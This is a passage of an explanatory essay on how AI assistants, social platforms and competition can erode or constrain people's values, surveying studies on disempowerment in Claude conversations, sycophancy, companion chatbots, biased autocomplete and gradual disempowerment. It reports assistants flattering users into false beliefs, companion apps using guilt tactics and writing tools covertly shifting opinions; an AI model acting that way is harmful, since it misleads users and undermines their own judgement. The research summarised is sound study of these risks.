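One possible fix is to exempt changes that people ask for, such as help with giving up smoking. That would cover Callard's aspirants, who set out to acquire a value. It wouldn't cover the man who watched the films, since he never asked to become more tolerant. It also leaves Alice's case unsettled, because she made two opposite requests.

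Holding people's values still can harm them too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants pull them towards a picture of their past values. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and people learn from experience which values suit the new ones. Leaving out chance and other people's influence, their equations imply that someone's values will settle at a distance of

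(*s*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

behind the values that suit their circumstances. Here *s* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how readily the person learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person.

With *s* at 1 and *w* at 0.1, a person with no assistant lags by 10. If the assistant pulls with a strength of 0.2 and updates at a rate of 0.1, the lag triples to 30. If it updates at 0.5, the lag is 14. Tomašev and colleagues therefore warn against assistants that can't adapt to their users. But in their model, values count as better the more closely they fit the surrounding society. They acknowledge that resisting a society can be a moral duty, and a person who lags behind a cruel society might be admirable.

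So a large gap from the baseline is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed using their measure partly in this way, to flag systems for investigation before deployment. For a system already in use, investigators could show people how their choices had changed since they joined, explain what the system had been rewarded for, and ask whether they would like to go back.

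## What people hand over to AI assistants

A woman has quarrelled with her brother about who should look after their mother. She describes the quarrel to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language. She asks whether he was trying to make her feel guilty and whether she was in the wrong, then asks for a message to send him.

A woman who has quarrelled with her brother can ask an AI assistant what he meant, what she owes him and how to word her reply. A recommender system can only infer what she cares about from her clicks and choose what to show her. A friend could give the same help as the assistant, and asking a friend doesn't normally erode anyone's values. But the assistant is available at any hour, and she may consult it about every quarrel for years.

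### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was partly studying itself. Some of the results are unflattering to it, though, and outsiders don't have access to the conversations.

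The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, which involves a plan to clear a forest, an assistant might convince someone that the forest is only scrubland. It might push her, without her noticing, to judge that economic needs outweigh nature, against her own values. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position. The second case, a distorted value judgement, is the closest to value erosion.

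A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he understands about his own health, and so could override his wishes even if she never does. Similarly, a user who keeps asking an assistant for rulings on right and wrong could end up with its values in place of her own. To find *actual* distortion, they looked for signs in the conversation, such as a user regretting a message she had sent or acting on a false belief.

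One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The figures in the last column aren't a share of those in the middle column, because the researchers also looked for actual distortion where the potential for it was only moderate.

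The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all use. But a user could reach "moderate" by regularly asking "what should I do?", as plenty of people do with their friends. The ratings are also rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference between "mild" and "moderate" changes whether a conversation counts towards the 8%.

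False beliefs most often came from flattery. Some users suspected that people were persecuting them, and the assistant confirmed it with growing emphasis. The cases where users' actions were actually distorted mostly involved messages to partners, relatives and people they hoped to date. These users sent what the assistant had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

### Why a change of values might not appear

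Sharma and colleagues detected no case of actually distorted value judgement, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't have seen a change that took months. They also depended on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A woman who gradually came to regard every family duty as manipulation wouldn't complain to the assistant about it, and if she realised ten years later what had happened, she would probably tell her brother rather than the assistant.

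Regret has the same weakness as the endorsement test, because it disappears along with the value. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" still held the standards by which they judged the message, but the man with the meal service would not have shown up in the data.

Still, the result shouldn't be ignored. The same method detected roughly 270 conversations with distorted actions, so if assistants often talked people into moral judgements that they soon disowned, some of those cases should have turned up too. Finding none in 1.5 million would normally suggest a rate below about two in a million for cases that the method can detect. That counts against a dramatic version of the worry, in which one long conversation overturns what somebody cares about. It leaves the slow version open. (Such cases may not be entirely absent, since the researchers do report user ratings for some in a separate set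 of conversations.)

### What the thumbs-up means

That separate set contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

Sharma and colleagues offer two readings of users' approval. Approval at the time may be a bad guide to what is good for people in the long run, in which case training assistants to win it is a mistake. Or people may have a robust desire to defer, and the ratings reflect what they want. The ratings can't settle this, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated an answer that asked them to decide for themselves. Asking them again after a month would help. Users who had visibly acted on false beliefs also gave above-average ratings,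 which suggests that they hadn't noticed the distortion and so weren't endorsing it.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training roughly as people would. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite too much deference. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering, so this part of training seems neither to encourage nor to discourage assistants from taking over people's judgements.

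Potential distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, even within the most personal topics, and especially from about June 2025. Users may have grown more willing to confide, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

### Flattery and being in the right

Experiments can test what observation can't, because researchers control what the assistant does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

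In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant over eight turns. Half got an assistant that took their side, and half got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in someone else's dispute. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Half of the flattered writers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

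These judgements were the same whether the assistant's tone was friendly or machine-like, and whether or not people were told that the advice came from a human. People trusted the flattering assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

The experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that approved with one that disapproved, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They tried neutral replies, but people tended to take them as approval.

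A woman who won't apologise because an assistant told her she was right may still believe that people should apologise when they are wrong. The flattery changed her view of the facts or of her own conduct, but not her standard. A year of flattery might weaken the standard too, if she never again thought she was wrong, but one conversation can't show that. The nearest evidence concerns relationships. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ibrahim and colleagues gave people flattering advice over a longer period and found that they became less satisfied with human company.

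People don't accept everything an assistant tells them, either. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an assistant's moral advice when the assistant gave bad reasons for it.

### Four weeks with a companion

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran one of the larger trials of AI companionship, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that strongly encouraged a relationship. Another 1,506 people talked to a model only once.

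At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over the month, people in every group became sadder when conversations ended and felt less understood. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

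Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting diverging from liking, a pattern that can lead to dependence. Their results also support the view that immediate approval is misleading, since people's first impressions overstated how engaging they would later find the warm versions. But sadness grew mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and a person can be sorry to lose something without depending on it.

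*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people became slightly less lonely over four weeks with a chatbot but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a better comparison, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals. Where such tactics work, the app's design partly explains how long people stay.

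Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to talk to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Some assistants had access to earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and some had no information about the user. How close people felt to the assistant and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

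None of these trials followed people long enough to find out whether friendship came to matter less to them. Someone who spends an hour less with friends may miss them just as much as before.

### Writing somebody else's opinion

The most direct evidence that an assistant can change what people think comes from writing tools. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with an autocomplete program that the researchers had biased towards a particular position. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards that position.

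Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed attitudes more than reading ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people partly persuade themselves when they write a view in their own words.

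Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in themselves. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help. This complicates asking whether someone would accept the history of a change once she heard it. She may keep her new opinion because she has reconsidered it or because the influence survives the explanation, and a short debriefing can't distinguish between these.

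Still, someone could change her mind about the death penalty, one of the issues in the experiments, while caring just as much about justice and mercy. The researchers also built in the bias deliberately and surveyed participants straight after the writing.

Other studies suggest how this influence occurs. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes writers who stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging the ones that appear on the screen. In Stephen Cave's terms, they still choose among options but generate fewer of their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The writers could edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly very slightly. In some cases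 the model had received only a number for how strongly the writer agreed, so it supplied the reasons itself. Writers still left more than 70% of those paragraphs unchanged. The model may have guessed their reasons well, or people may have accepted reasons that weren't theirs because they agreed with the conclusion.

### Do assistants leave the deciding to people?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistants rather than their users. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 500 queries for each of six behaviours that the researchers think support agency. Twenty-five assistants answered the queries, and another model marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The averages below are percentages of full marks.

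| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids manipulating values | puts an unusual value ahead of something conventional, such as money | 42.1 |
| Corrects misinformation | includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6 |
| Defers important decisions | asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2 |
| Encourages learning | asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
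| Keeps social boundaries | proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |
| Asks clarifying questions | leaves out something the assistant needs to know | 24.2 |

No company did well on everything. Anthropic's assistants scored highest overall but lowest at leaving users' values alone. Nor did scores rise steadily with each new generation. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% for keeping social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. An assistant that can turn down the role of boyfriend may therefore stop doing so when the company trains its successor differently. (Companies have since replaced even the newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.)

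The scores depend on contestable ideas of what agency requires. When a simulated user asked for a decision, the typical assistant hesitated and then recommended something, which lowered its score. But the woman who asks what to do about her brother can still reject a recommendation, and refusing to give one might leave her stuck. The researchers chose odd values for the test, such as a love of palindromes, to avoid political and religious disputes. If an assistant steers someone away from palindromes, that doesn't show it would steer the woman away from her family.

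People disagree about these judgements too. When 468 people assessed a sample of the answers, their agreement with one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The marking model's agreement with their average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

### Handing over the task or the standard

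The experiments show that delegating a task to an AI assistant can also affect the person who delegates it. People who let an assistant judge a quarrel become more sure of themselves, and people who let it finish their sentences can pick up its opinions without noticing. But none of the studies measured people's lasting values before and after they used an assistant, and the companion trials lasted only weeks.

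A year-long study could ask people how much they care about honesty, loyalty or looking after relatives, and then let half of them use an assistant for personal decisions. It should also test how they decide without one, since their decisions may change even if the values they profess stay the same. For instance, a participant could write to her brother unaided and then read several drafts by an assistant. If she can still tell which drafts she would be ashamed to send, she has kept her own standard even if the assistant now does some of her writing.

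## How one person's choice limits another's

A person can keep her standards and still lose the chance to live by them because other people have chosen differently. Suppose the sister of the man with the meal service belongs to a group of six friends who take turns cooking on Saturdays. Each cooks once every six weeks and eats well on the other five Saturdays. Then two sign up for meal deliveries and drop out. Each of the other four has to cook every fourth Saturday, which is too much for one of them, so she leaves as well, and the last three give up by Christmas.

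Nobody forced the sister to do anything, and none of her friends meant to end the suppers. But the custom has ended, so she can't take part in it even though she can still cook.

She cares about the suppers as much as ever, so her values haven't eroded. But after a few years of quiet Saturdays she may decide, like Elster's fox, that the suppers were never much fun.

### A trap in numbers

Suppose every student at a college has to decide whether to join a social media app. The table gives invented scores for two such apps, one fun and one dull, where 0 is life before the app existed. Refusing gets worse as other students join, because they start making their plans on the app. Only the fun app has any value to a lone user. Both apps get worse as they fill up with people showing off.

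| Share of other students who join | Refuse | Join the fun app | Join the dull app |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A quarter | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Half | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| All | −10 | −4 | −4 |

Joining the fun app beats refusing in every row. So every student joins and ends up at −4, although they would all be at 0 if nobody had joined. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. (The law school deans who despised the rankings but chased them were in a similar position.)

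No student wants to be the first to join the dull app. But once more than a quarter of the students use it, each of the others would do better to join, and they all end up at −4 again.

The fun app is harder for students to quit as a group than the dull one. If everyone quit the dull app together, nobody would want to go back alone. With the fun app, each student could gain 2 by going back after everyone had quit, so they would need some way of holding one another to an agreement to stay off it.

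UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. "Instigators" join a platform early to gain status, and "resistors", who dislike it, follow when staying away becomes worse for them than joining. Even a dull app can reach a quarter of the students if a few people like it more than the rest do. The economists compare such platforms to parties that people attend only because everyone else is going.

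A company can attract users by improving its app or by making life without it worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts, and X blocks them from seeing full threads.

### What students would give up

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether real students are in this position. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok, Instagram or map apps. They repeatedly asked users to choose between keeping an account and giving it up for four weeks in return for money. To give students a reason to answer honestly, they told them that one student at each university would get a real offer.

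The economists then described a mass deactivation that they would carry out if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. The dollar figures below are averages.

| Question | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to leave alone for four weeks | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed if the economists asked fellow students to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Money they would give up for all participating students, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |
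| Share who would give up something for that | 60 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33 per cent | 57 per cent |

So the average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have given up $24 for everyone to leave. Students who didn't use TikTok would have given up even more, $65 on average. With non-users included, 57 per cent of students preferred a world without TikTok and 58 per cent a world without Instagram. (Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, gives $59 and $28 for TikTok. Those numbers match Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, which they later revised.)

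These results are good evidence that many users are in a trap, but weaker evidence that most are. For each platform, only one of the last two rows shows a majority. The two measures can differ because a student might love a month off TikTok with her friends and still not want it to disappear entirely. The median Instagram user would also have needed about $10 to accept the shared break, so a minority with strong feelings produced the average.

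Only 5 per cent of the students preferred a world without map apps, and on average they would have needed payment to give up those apps together, so they weren't hostile to technology in general. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said they stayed partly because they feared missing out. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so some of them also have the same self-control problem as the woman with the phone.

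Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was selective. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, a smaller share than among those who took part.

No mass deactivation happened, because the economists didn't recruit enough students at any university. They concede that their instructions, which made one sound likely, came close to deception. The $24 is therefore what students expected a shared break to be worth, and nobody knows whether they would have valued it that much after taking one. Some of the economists have a stake in the idea, because they founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take such breaks together. It shares its name with the sobriety app that Ridge discusses.

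The closest thing to a replication is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, by three of the same four economists and two others. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for three months of a leading AI service for their teenagers. Parents offered more when they thought more of the other teenagers used AI. Bursztyn and colleagues report that such social forces raised what parents would pay by over 60 per cent. Telling parents about possible harms didn't reduce demand, but it did increase support for banning AI in schools. A parent can consistently want a ban and still buy the subscription, for the same reason that a student can dislike Instagram and stay on it.

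### When refusing needs a reason

In the app example, refusing gets worse because other people join. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that a new option can also make refusing worse in a more direct way. He was disputing the common assumption, spelled out in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that an option can't hurt people who don't want it, because they can decline it.

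Dworkin replied that once people can choose an outcome, others can hold them responsible for it. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Before such tests existed, parents whose child had Down's syndrome hadn't chosen to have a child with the condition. Once a test and legal abortion are available, having the child is a decision, and a relative or an insurer may ask the parents to justify it. A couple who would never have ended the pregnancy gain nothing from the option, but may now have to explain themselves.

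Stanners (2017) lists this responsibility separately from pressure to conform, another harm that Dworkin describes. The couple might feel responsible even if everyone around them is kind about it. Relatives might also push them to take the test.

David Velleman made a similar argument about assisted dying. A very ill woman who can't choose to die goes on living without having to justify it. If she can choose, she may feel she has to give her family a reason for staying alive, and she may not want to live on those terms. Work phones have a milder version of the same effect. A clerk who went home at six in 1975 was out of reach, but now that a message can arrive at nine in the evening, not answering means ignoring it.

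The size of this harm depends on how people treat someone who refuses. If nobody questions the couple and the law stops insurers from doing so, they have much less to fear. Dworkin's argument shouldn't count as a general case against new options. Once women could enter the professions, some housewives had to explain why they stayed at home, but that was not a good reason to keep women out.

### The case for more choice

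In *Do we have too much choice?*, Schmidt (2025) defends what he calls Liberal Optimism, the view that societies should keep expanding freedom of choice far beyond what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. His opponents hold that extra choice has little or no value once people reach roughly that level.

Schmidt compares choice to money, which is worth having before one knows what to spend it on. People's tastes and priorities change more than they expect, so they have good reason to keep their options open. They can also learn from other people's experiments in living, so one person's choice can widen another's as well as limit it. A neighbour who has never cooked might join one of the sister's suppers and discover that he wants to cook.

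He accepts that an extra option can sometimes leave a person worse off, but argues that examples like Dworkin's show somebody worse off for a while, not that a whole society has too much choice. A police officer may occasionally wish she could suspend the rule of law, but that doesn't mean her country should have less of it. Where a particular option does harm, he would deal with that option rather than restrict choice in general, just as nobody would cut everyone's income because money can buy cigarettes.

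The point about time doesn't hold for the parents in Dworkin's case, who may have to justify their decision for as long as the child lives. The argument for dealing with particular options is stronger, because better treatment of parents who decline a test would help them without taking the test away from anyone else.

Schmidt also discusses the psychological evidence that having many options overwhelms people. A review of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero, with harm in some studies and benefit in others. But most of this research concerns shoppers choosing between products, so it can't show what happens when one group's purchases remove another group's way of life.

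Schmidt's own account of freedom recognises that loss. He holds that withdrawing an option reduces people's freedom more than never offering it would, so constantly replacing options can leave people with less choice. A delivery service that ended every supper club in a town might have this effect, even with 200 dishes on its menu. By the same reasoning, banning the service would take an option away from the people who enjoy it. Liberal Optimism therefore doesn't settle whether a new product is welcome until someone has counted the options it removes as well as those it adds.

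### Competition over long periods

Over many generations, a value can become rare without anyone giving it up. Imagine two communities of equal size. One spends part of its wealth on festivals and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent. Even if the first community loves festivals as much as ever, it will make up about 27 per cent of the total after 100 years and less than 1 per cent after 500.

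The smaller community would also be about 20,000 times as numerous as when it started, so a smaller share needn't harm it. A smaller share becomes dangerous if the two communities compete for something limited, such as land, and the larger one can outbid or overpower the smaller.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case of this kind of selection, among minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules, until no conscious being is left. In another, they remain conscious but do nothing but work, because those who make time for anything else lose out.

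His argument needs three premises:

1. Ways of living differ in how well they compete, and the successful ones spread.
2. The activities that make life worthwhile use up resources without helping anyone compete.
3. Nobody is able to restrain the competition.

The second premise is doubtful for human beings, who evolved under competition and still sing, joke and fall in love. Bostrom suggests that some of these activities may have been advantageous because they displayed abilities that are hard to fake. If an easy test could reveal the same abilities, singing might become a waste of effort. This could happen, but Bostrom doesn't show that it will.

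*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route that would take fewer generations. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. The paper also assumes that AI systems will become able to replace people in most of these roles, and that competition will punish any firm or country that declines to replace them.

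Kulveit and colleagues conclude that institutions could gradually stop responding to what people want, even if no AI system tries to take over. Each firm that automates a job may be making a sensible decision. People would still have votes and might have money, but Kulveit and colleagues expect both to lose their effect, because economic power influences politics and culture.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still rely on younger people to pay taxes and keep the state running. States that live on oil revenue are perhaps a closer comparison. Some largely ignore their citizens, but Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil, does not. A government's dependence on its citizens may therefore matter most while a country is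 building its institutions and less once it has good ones. Norway is only limited evidence for this, though, because it still needs its people for nearly everything except revenue.

In this scenario, people at first keep their values but lose the power to act on them. Those values could then erode if children grow up in a culture that people no longer shape, because the children might never acquire their parents' values.

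### Changing the payoffs

The main reply to all these arguments is that people can coordinate. An agreement, a tax or a rule can change the scores in the app example.

A small change may not be enough, though. When every student is on the dull app, each user harms the others by about 2 in total, so an economist might propose a tax of 2. Joining would then be worth −6, which is still better than −10, so nobody would leave. Only a tax above 6 would empty the app. UNSW Business School reports that Akerlof, Holden and Thornton also conclude that a tax matched to the harm each user causes may fail to dislodge a bad network.

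Once the dull app was empty, the college could drop the tax, because nobody would want to be the first to return. With the fun app, the college would have to keep a tax of more than 2 for good. The sister's suppers are like the dull app, which is the easier case. If she can persuade three or four friends to start again in the same month, they should continue without being made to.

The student experiment suggests that TikTok and Instagram are more like the fun app. Users still wanted almost $40 to leave even if the economists also asked their fellow students to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that helping people leave together might not be enough to free them. But the rest of the world would have stayed on both platforms during that break, so the experiment can't show what students would do if everyone they knew had left.

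The competition Bostrom describes works like the fun app, but on a much larger scale. If every community agreed to protect its festivals, one that secretly reinvested everything would pull ahead. He therefore thinks that, under some conditions, only worldwide coordination could work, through a body or rules strong enough to change which ways of living succeed. Kulveit and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because the governments that would have to restrain automation also compete with one another. Any arrangement powerful enough to enforce an agreement among them all could also enforce a bad one, and governments would find it much harder to leave than people would find it to leave a supper club.

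## Restrictions that people choose for themselves

A supper club collapses if its members can drop out whenever they like, but a world agreement that nobody can leave might become a tyranny. A person who makes rules only for himself must also decide how binding to make them. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release.

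Jon Elster made Ulysses having himself tied to the mast the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Self-binding means using a commitment device, which in Elster's account must rely on something outside the person's own mind, such as ropes or a crew with orders. A resolution to ignore the Sirens wouldn't count, because Ulysses could drop it as soon as they began to sing.

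The ropes protect something Ulysses cares about, getting home alive. But a woman who joins a cult, signs over her house and promises never to speak to her family has also chosen restrictions that make it hard to change her mind. Both of them chose their restrictions, so the difference between the two cases must be in the restrictions themselves.

### Giving someone else the key

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about self-command in the 1980s, describes a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addicts with a kind of voluntary blackmail. A patient who was a doctor could write to the state medical board, confess to using cocaine and ask it to revoke his licence. The clinic kept the letter, tested him at random, and would post it if he tested positive. He needed the clinic because courts don't enforce promises that people make to themselves, and a person who makes such a promise can also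 release himself from it.

Schelling didn't assume that the earlier self should always win. He imagines a pregnant woman who asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it, and who then does beg. If this is her third child, she knew what she was asking for, and the doctor has some reason to hold her to her original request. If it is her first, she may have changed her mind because she has learned how much it hurts.

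Psychiatric advance directives raise the same problem. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder writes down how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes manic. Mania can feel wonderful, so she may refuse treatment even while she is spending her savings. Some directives, often called Ulysses contracts, authorise doctors to treat her even if she objects at the time.

Ulysses's crew knew when they had passed the Sirens, but doctors have to judge whether the woman is ill or has changed her mind. If they are too quick to call her ill, they could use the directive she signed to force a drug on her that she has good reasons to refuse. She can reduce this risk by naming the signs that should count as evidence of illness, such as three nights without sleep, and by keeping the right to cancel the directive whenever she is well.

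### Locked savings

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a commitment device on clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid ordinary interest but locked the money until a date or savings total that the client had set. Even so, 202 clients (28 per cent) opened one, nearly half of them to save for a celebration such as Christmas.

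After 12 months, average savings among everyone who received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. The difference amounted to only 411 pesos, or about $8. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they knew they needed help. A client could still withdraw her money by showing a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or proof that she was moving away, but nobody did so in the first six months.

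The lock may also have protected the savings from other people, since a wife with a locked account can truthfully tell her husband that she can't get at the money. IPA's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with low bargaining power to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

But many clients failed, which the averages don't show. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, points out that half of the clients who opened these accounts never made a second deposit. Of the 62 who set a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

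In John's trial, also in the Philippines, a bank offered people an account that required regular deposits. Customers chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they fell behind. The offer raised savings by 429 pesos on average, about three times as much as a lock on withdrawals did. Yet 55 per cent of those who opened the account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Most of them stopped depositing right after the opening deposit, so they saved hardly anything.

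John suspects that many people set the penalty too low because they underestimated their own present bias. Suppose a deposit costs a woman 10 units of comfort today and will bring her 12 later. If she gives later benefits 0.7 of their full weight, the 12 feels like 8.4, and she will skip the deposit unless the penalty is more than 1.6. But if she thinks her weight is 0.8, she expects the 12 to feel like 9.6, and a penalty of 1 looks like plenty. So she agrees to a penalty of 1, skips the deposit and pays. She would have done better with a stricter contract or with none. (A very high penalty has its own risk, since she may lose her job and be unable to pay in.)

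The results fit this explanation. People who seemed to understand their own weakness were less likely to join, but those of them who signed up chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

These accounts harmed some customers, but there is no sign that they changed anyone's values. Like self-imposed phone limits, they were meant to help people carry out plans they already had. People who bind themselves against a change in their values take a bigger risk, because their later selves may never be glad they did.

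### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

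A person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it, so the husband seems able to release his wife. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably disagree, because she gave her word to the young man and may feel that he is no longer there to release her. Parfit means this as more than a figure of speech. He thinks that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken over a lifetime.

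But thinking of them as two people also weakens the young man's claim. If the middle-aged man is somebody else, it is unclear what right the young man had to dispose of his land. If they are the same person, the middle-aged man can presumably cancel his own plan. It may be true that the peasants ought to have the land anyway, but then the reason for the gift is justice to the peasants, which would apply even if the nobleman had never been a socialist.

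Such a document can also protect bad values, as a fixed stopping point can. A young landlord who fears that age will make him generous could use one to protect his current values.

The restraint on Ulysses is easier to justify, because he expects to want the same things after the song as before it and can thank his crew an hour later. Nobody expects the nobleman to return to the ideals of his youth, so his wife can't justify her refusal by saying that he will thank her.

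She could look instead at why he changed his mind. If comfort and rich friends weakened his ideals, he has suffered the erosion he feared. But if he has watched neighbouring estates go to the peasants and seen moneylenders own the land within five years, he has learned something, and her promise stops him from acting on it. He should have asked her to refuse unless he could give her a reason that would have moved him at 25. She would have to be a shrewd and honest judge, but she could then protect his ideals from drift without preventing him from learning.

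### Selling oneself into slavery

The nobleman gives up his land but can do as he likes with the rest of his life. John Stuart Mill considers a more extreme bargain in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man sells himself as a slave. Mill thinks the law should treat the contract as void. His argument has five steps:

1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. A person's choice is also evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable.
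2. A man who sells himself gives up all use of his liberty after that single act.
3. He therefore defeats the very purpose that justified letting him make the choice.
4. From then on, the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave.
5. So the principle of liberty doesn't require anyone to uphold the sale.

In Mill's words, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom."

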